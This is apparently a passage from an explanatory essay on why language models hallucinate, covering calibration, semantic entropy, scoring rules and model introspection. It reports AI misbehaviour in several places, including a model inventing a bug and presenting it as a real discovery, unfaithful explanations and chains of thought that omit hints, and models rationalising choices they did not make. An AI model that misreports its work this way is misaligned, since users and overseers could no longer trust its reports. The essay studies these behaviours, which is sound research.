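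The network can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. To make an answer that means "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, whether that token is "Paris" or "The". When the answer depends on a long calculation, the network usually has no such estimate, which would explain why a chain of thought disturbs calibration.

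The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a base model's 50 answers would be distributed. They did this for five Qwen2.5 models and three answer styles on school mathematics. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. This suggests that before a base model writes anything, its network often contains information about how scattered its answers will be.

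That information concerns the model's own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the network needs to predict only which answer it will give, not which one is correct. Training links the two by adjusting the spread of answers to match how often they are right on similar questions. They would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on a set of popular misconceptions, where the questions differ from ordinary text. Their results also cover only open models. Commercial assistants have had further training, so good calibration in base models does not guarantee it in them.

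### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use the spread of answers to detect confabulations. Their method has three steps. It samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu" do in reply to a question about Obama's birthplace. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

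H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. The grouping matters because wording varies even when the model's confidence is high. If ten answers all mean Honolulu, but one wording appears five times, another three times and a third twice, the entropy of the wordings is 1.03, while the semantic entropy is 0. The table gives three invented sets of ten answers.

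| Question | Answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland 4, Denver 3, Chicago 2, Leeds 1 | 1.28 |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu 10 | 0 |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Chicago 10 | 0 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a real case like the first row. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. The correct date is in autumn. Three different answers give an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three samples.

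According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-based confidence measures, both on open-domain questions and in longer texts. A program could also raise accuracy by answering only when the entropy was low. The method needs no retraining or access to hidden states.

The method isn't designed to catch the kind of error in the last row of the table. If a model gives the same false answer every time, the entropy is 0, just as it is for a well-known fact. The method would therefore miss most of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found in models that had the right answer, as well as myths learned from the training text.

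High entropy can also be a false alarm. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, because 74 of them are composite, but its semantic entropy would be very high, at up to 4.6.

Semantic entropy measures whether an answer is arbitrary, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition of confabulation. But it is a property of a set of runs, and high entropy could come from one process with weak information or from a separate process that picks answers at random.

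### A calibrated model that states false dates

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, one at a time. The training text often mentions the birthdays of 800 of them, and for these the model gives the correct date a probability of nearly 1. It has learned nothing about the other 200, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or about 0.0027.

The model is perfectly calibrated. Answers with a confidence of 1 are always right, and answers with a confidence of 1/365 are right one time in 365. But when a program samples one date for each of the 1,000 people, the model will state about 199 false birthdays, and these will look as definite as the correct ones.

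Two papers generalize this example. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that such errors must occur at a certain rate for facts that follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which they wrote with two colleagues at OpenAI, derives a similar conclusion from a more general result about distinguishing true statements from false ones.

### From judging statements to generating them

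The general result starts with an exam. Half of the statements in it are valid ones from the training text, and half are chosen at random from all the plausible errors. The language model serves as the judge. If there are E possible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability of generating that statement is above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Let j be the share of the exam that it misjudges and V the number of valid statements. Then

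error rate ≥ 2j − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes separately. The first is to accept an error. Each error appears in the exam with probability 1/(2E), but the model accepts an error only if it generates that error with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to j.

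The second mistake is to reject a valid statement. Only half of the exam comes from the training text, so the rejected valid statements are twice as common in that text as in the exam. A calibrated model gives rejected statements about the same total probability as the training text does. At most V of them are valid, and each gets a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones get at most V/E in total. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

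If there are many more possible errors than valid statements and the model is well calibrated, it generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements in the exam. The argument doesn't depend on next-token prediction or on how the network works.

### Facts that appear once

To apply this to birthdays, one needs to know how badly the model must do in the exam. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, what the model learns can't depend on the true date. Suppose it accepts a share a of all possible dates for that person. It then wrongly rejects the true date with a probability of 1 − a, and wrongly accepts a random false date with a probability of a. Since half of the exam statements are true and half are false, its chance of a mistake is

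½(1 − a) + ½a = ½

The judge does no better than a coin toss on such people, so 2j is at least the share of questions about facts missing from the training text.

Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share. Take one statement at random out of the training text and check whether the rest of the text contains the same fact. It doesn't if, and only if, the fact appeared exactly once. The share of statements whose fact appears once, s, is therefore a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. With N training examples and at least E wrong answers to every question, the full result is

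error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. Suppose there are 100 million birthday statements, and 20 percent of them concern a birthday mentioned only once. Each question has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146. The error rate is then at least 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.90, and the formula would give no useful lower bound.

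### Assumptions and objections

Kalai and Vempala's original proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the training text has no errors, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. The later paper adds prompts and the option of saying "I don't know", but assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. False training text or unfamiliar questions would usually lead to more errors, so these simplifications matter less than they might seem.

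The assumption that facts follow no pattern matters more. The proof requires that no unseen fact be much more likely than the others. Birthdays come close to meeting this condition, but birthplaces don't, since a name can suggest a country. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to publications, which usually appear in many places. The theorem doesn't explain why Claude credited Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, because well-known papers and their authors often appear together in training text.

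*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even one it reached by correctly combining two facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* partly avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

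The word "calibrated" also has an unusual meaning in these proofs. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements occur in text, not how often its answers are right. If the birthday model said "I don't know" for all 200 unfamiliar people, it would make no errors, and its confidence in its other answers would still be accurate. But it would count as miscalibrated because the training text gives dates for these people. Its δ would be 0.2, which would cancel the 0.2 from missing facts. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is therefore easy to misread, and Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable. The later paper describes, as an example, a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise declines.

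The reason for assuming that pretrained models have a small δ is similar to Nakkiran and colleagues' argument. If δ isn't 0, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements by the same factor would reduce the loss, and training should make such a simple improvement. This reasoning applies only to pretraining, so the theorems don't explain why errors survive in chat models.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

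*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose any. For the 200 unfamiliar people, giving random dates would earn about half a point in total and produce 199 false statements, while declining to answer would earn nothing. The paper examined ten popular tests. Nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

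The proposed alternative states a confidence threshold t in the question and takes away t/(1 − t) points for an error. If a model answers with a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expression by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Declining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. With a threshold of 0.5, guessing the 200 unfamiliar birthdays would lose about 199 points.

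This shows what a model should do to score well, not what developers' tests have caused models to do. The paper doesn't compare models trained under the two rules. Developers also reward models for other things, and the paper cites several training methods that have reduced hallucinations. The incentive exists, but we don't know how much it contributes to hallucinations.

To follow the new rule, a model would need to estimate p and compare the estimate with t. If changing the estimate made the model answer or decline, that would satisfy the control reading of the question. The mechanism would still be a gate like the one in Claude, which affects whether the model answers and not how it produces the answer.

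### One predictor or two

The birthday model needs no separate mode for inventing dates. It assigns probabilities to all 365 dates for each person, and only the concentration of those probabilities differs between a true date it gives confidently and a false one it picks arbitrarily. In an intermediate case, where the training text mentioned that someone's birthday fell in December, the model could spread its probability over 31 dates and be right one time in 31. The same predictor can be calibrated in all of these cases.

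But calibration doesn't rule out two modes either. To show that the limit on errors can't be raised much, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that stores the date for every person in the training text and picks a random date for everyone else. The program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the share of facts seen once. It also has two modes, because it looks up some dates and makes up the rest. Someone who saw only its dates and probabilities couldn't distinguish it from the single predictor.

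Calibration supports the view that the model has a readable state. If a base model's confidence ranges from low to high and matches its accuracy, the model must carry graded information about its reliability, which an observer can read from repeated answers. This information applies to groups of answers. Among answers with a confidence of 0.6, four in ten are wrong, but an observer can't tell which ones from the confidence alone. A probe that could separate the wrong answers from the right ones would be using information beyond that confidence.

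Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a base model's hidden states should contain little information about correctness that its output probabilities don't already reflect. If a simple signal in the hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones, pretraining could have used it to improve those probabilities and lower the loss. Orgad and colleagues' trivia results fit this prediction. Their probe did no better than the output probabilities in the base version of Mistral-7B, but it clearly outperformed the lowest logit in the instruction-tuned version. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models with slightly different output measures. Still, some of the error signal that seems hidden in chat models may have been present in the base model's probabilities before later training distorted them. Gekhman and colleagues found their hidden knowledge in instruction-tuned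 models, and repeating their test on the base versions would show how much of it was already in the output.

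## Whether a model can report which of the two it is doing

Researchers can judge whether an answer is reliable by sampling the model many times or by training a probe. Asking the model whether it worked the answer out or made it up would be much easier, but its reply would be useful only if the computation behind the answer also shaped the reply. In one well-documented case, it apparently did not.

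### A false account of a correct sum

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

The attribution graph shows a different method, with two parallel pathways. One estimates the total. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a lookup feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the published graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The researchers also graphed the conversation in which they asked for the explanation, and found that the same features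 produced the 95.

Claude's explanation is a confabulation in the broad sense, even though the answer is correct. Every equation in it is true, and the step 6 + 9 = 15 resembles the lookup, but Claude did not follow the procedure it described. Anyone who knew school arithmetic could have written the same explanation without knowing anything about Claude.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in separate ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. Training forms the circuits that do the adding by adjusting the model's parameters, and the training text doesn't describe those circuits.

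The same lookup feature also works in text that doesn't mention addition. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year, because 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A model asked about that date might easily reply that it had remembered the year, even though it had calculated it.

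Claude did calculate 36 + 59 before explaining how, but it apparently did no calculation in the cosine problem, where it claimed to have used a calculator. A user who saw only the two accounts could not tell which answer Claude had worked out. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) similarly argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's description of how it wrote a creative work is not a valid example of introspection.

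### Causes that written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is more likely to be accurate than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can depend on it. It can still leave out what influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks.

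Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint suggesting an answer. If the hint made the model switch to that answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged using the hint in its chain of thought.

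The researchers used six kinds of hint. Three were fairly innocent: a user's suggestion, an answer attributed to the model earlier in the conversation, and a visual pattern that marked the correct options. The other three put the answer in the question's metadata, in the code of a grading program, or in a message saying that someone had obtained it without authorization. On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and R1 in 39 percent. When the hint was the message about unauthorized access, Claude acknowledged it in 41 percent of cases and R1 in 19 percent.

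These rates are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a complete record, but they don't measure access to internal states. The hint was in the prompt, so the model could have mentioned it just by copying the text. It may have left the hint out because its training favored reasoning that looks like a proper derivation. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for current models.

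### Detecting an injected concept

A model's account of itself is hard to check when nobody knows what is happening inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, the addition study's lead author, got around this by putting a known state into the model and asking the model about it, a method called concept injection. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes the method as targeted digital neurosurgery.

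Lindsey extracted a pattern of activity linked to a concept, for example from text in all capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), prints the full prompt for its version of the test. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.

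In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey reports injecting the concept of capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. Claude immediately wrote that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, which it linked to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about shouting when it reported noticing the thought, so it couldn't have worked out the concept by reading its own reply.

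The Decoder reports in *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* that Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in only about 20 percent of trials with 50 concepts, and did better with abstract ideas such as justice than with concrete objects. Brodsky, in *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, gives about the same rate for Opus 4 and 4.1. In one failed trial with the concept of an ocean, the model denied noticing anything unusual but then described oceans as calm. When the researchers injected a concept too strongly, it overwhelmed the model, which in one case began talking about how healthy fruit and vegetables are.

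As with the sum, a correct answer may come with an invented description. Opus 4.1 also described the injected thought as overly intense and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the prompt may have primed these details, which may not reflect anything in the model's internal state.

### Explanations without introspection

In the injection test, a model has to detect that a concept was injected and then name it, but it could name the concept without detecting the injection. An injected concept makes related words more likely, so a model that claims for some other reason to have detected a thought may then name whichever concept is most active. Suppose a model claims to detect a thought in 30 of 100 trials with an injection and in 30 of 100 without one. It has detected nothing, even if it names the right concept in all 30 of the injected trials where it claims a detection. *Mechanisms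 of Introspective Awareness* is therefore right to score detection separately from identification.

Training text could also teach a model to give convincing reports. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms* points out that the internet is full of people describing their own thoughts. A model learns to predict what such people would write, which the commenter calls "training in acting". This could explain why a model talks fluently about its thoughts, but not how it could name the right concept when nothing in the conversation suggests it.

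The dispute depends partly on what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan accept a minimal example in which a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is. But a reader could make the same inference by noticing how erratic the model's text is. For this reason, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments on temperature, models could appear to meet the looser definition while failing the stricter one.

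The injection results do better by this standard if the third party has only the transcript. A reader couldn't have guessed that the concept was shouting before Claude mentioned it. But a third party who can also see the hidden states might be able to identify the concept with a simple probe more reliably than Claude, which succeeded in only one trial out of five.

Brodsky quotes David Cox of IBM Research, who isn't surprised that a model can monitor its own processes to some extent if doing so helps it with its task. This modest claim may be enough here, because a useful report of guessing would need only a reliable link between the state that produced the guess and the words of the report, not anything like human self-awareness.

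### What a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal information that such reports draw on. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. It measures how a small change to the hidden state h at layer l affects the final hidden states at the same position and later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand texts:

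J = average of (change in final hidden state / change in h)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into vocabulary scores, and norm rescales the result. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words the model is generally disposed to say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the hidden states. The researchers found about 25 of these directions active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together, these directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the hidden states.

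This small part of the activity has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Swapping its direction for that of "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The researchers also split concept representations into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent, although the remainder held about 93 percent of the variation.

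The same directions also represent reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens before the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Swaps like this changed the answer as predicted in 54 percent of 50 two-step questions with Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

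Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the injection test. They first injected nothing and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The claim was false, but the word wasn't arbitrary, because "elephant" had already appeared in the lens while the model was reading the question. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning. It reported the injected concept in most trials of this kind.

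This experiment measured whether the model named the concept, so the result is stronger evidence about identification than about detection. It does show that the model's report depends on its internal activity. In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that seemed best suited to passing lens directions between positions, and the rate at which the model reported the injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling random heads had no such effect.

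### Information that a model uses but doesn't report

A model can also use information that doesn't pass through these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. The pattern held across eight passages.

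Another test used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the reply from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines. So a question can put information the model was already using into a form it can report.

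This suggests how a model could do a sum correctly and then describe its method wrongly. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so the intermediate results were in a form the model could report. But a model could have access to the 21 without having access to whatever lookup produced it, and describe the textbook method instead. The researchers did not test this explanation on the addition case.

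### Whether the study tested invented answers

None of the main experiments asked the model an obscure factual question, let it invent an answer, and then checked whether it could report having invented it, though several came close.

In one case of deliberate fabrication, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 during testing to find a bug in some code. The model found none, inserted one, and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it wrote anything about deception. This is closer to a lie than to a confabulation, because the model had the information that the bug was not genuine.

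In another test, the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country. Words such as "false" and "despite" appeared in the lens, and the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. It had presumably learned the correct facts, so the result doesn't show what happens when it has no correct answer to compare with the one it gives.

The model behaved very differently when a choice had no correct answer, such as one between animal welfare and cheap food, and the researchers began its reply with the option it disfavored. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the option it had been given. It gave reasons for a choice it hadn't made and left out the conflict. This is some of the most recent evidence that a model's stated reasons can omit relevant internal information, though the setup was unusual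 because the model didn't write the start of its own reply.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The model remained fluent, but some of its predictions became generic instead of fitting the context. Its multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but its scores on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. These failures may resemble confabulation, but the researchers scored the answers for accuracy and didn't ask the model whether it was guessing.

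The paper discusses confabulation in connection with reports of experience. Removing lens directions made the model's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical. It had the same effect on descriptions of other people's experiences, so the change shows where such language comes from but not whether the reports are accurate.

### Knowing that an answer is invented

A model might detect an injected concept because it is out of place in the conversation. An invented birthplace, such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, comes from the model's ordinary computation and fits the question well. It differs from a recalled birthplace in that the model has little information about Johnston. To report this, the model would have to detect that information is missing, and the injection test doesn't measure whether it can.

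In Lindsey's most relevant experiment, the researchers made a model output "bread" where another answer was expected, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually apologised and corrected itself. But if they had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, it claimed it had meant the word and gave reasons for thinking of bread. The Decoder reports that the team takes this as evidence that the model refers back to its earlier internal states.

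That would be a real form of access, but it would not reveal a confabulation. When a model invents "Portland", its hidden states favor "Portland", so the check should classify the answer as intended. The bread test distinguishes words the model generated from words someone else inserted into its response, and the model generates both recalled and invented answers itself.

A model can sometimes admit a fabrication when the text it is given contains the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 the transcripts of 27 tasks in which an agent had failed to find a bug and created one, and asked for a progress report. They scored dishonesty from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training the model to reflect on ethical principles when asked lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. However, the model only had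 to report what it could read, because the transcripts showed the agent editing the code. When a model invents someone's birthplace, the text contains no similar record of the invention.

Asking models about their own answers gives more direct evidence. P(True) and P(IK) can both predict better than chance whether a model's answer is right. But they estimate whether an answer is correct, not how the model produced it, and a model could give a high P(True) to a myth it had recalled or to an invention that sounded right. A low estimate for an obscure person also may not count as introspection by Song and colleagues' standard, because someone could often make the same prediction by looking up how often people read about that person.

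Claude's default refusal is better evidence of access to a relevant internal state, because a signal of missing knowledge helped Claude say truthfully what it knew about Michael Batkin. But the signal worked by preventing a guess. To make Claude guess a sport, the researchers suppressed the features that might have let it honestly report that it was guessing.

Telling a model to report or withhold its guesses doesn't reliably work. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai even though it was told to answer only if it knew, and the model that got 14 × 14 wrong confirmed its answer when asked to check it.
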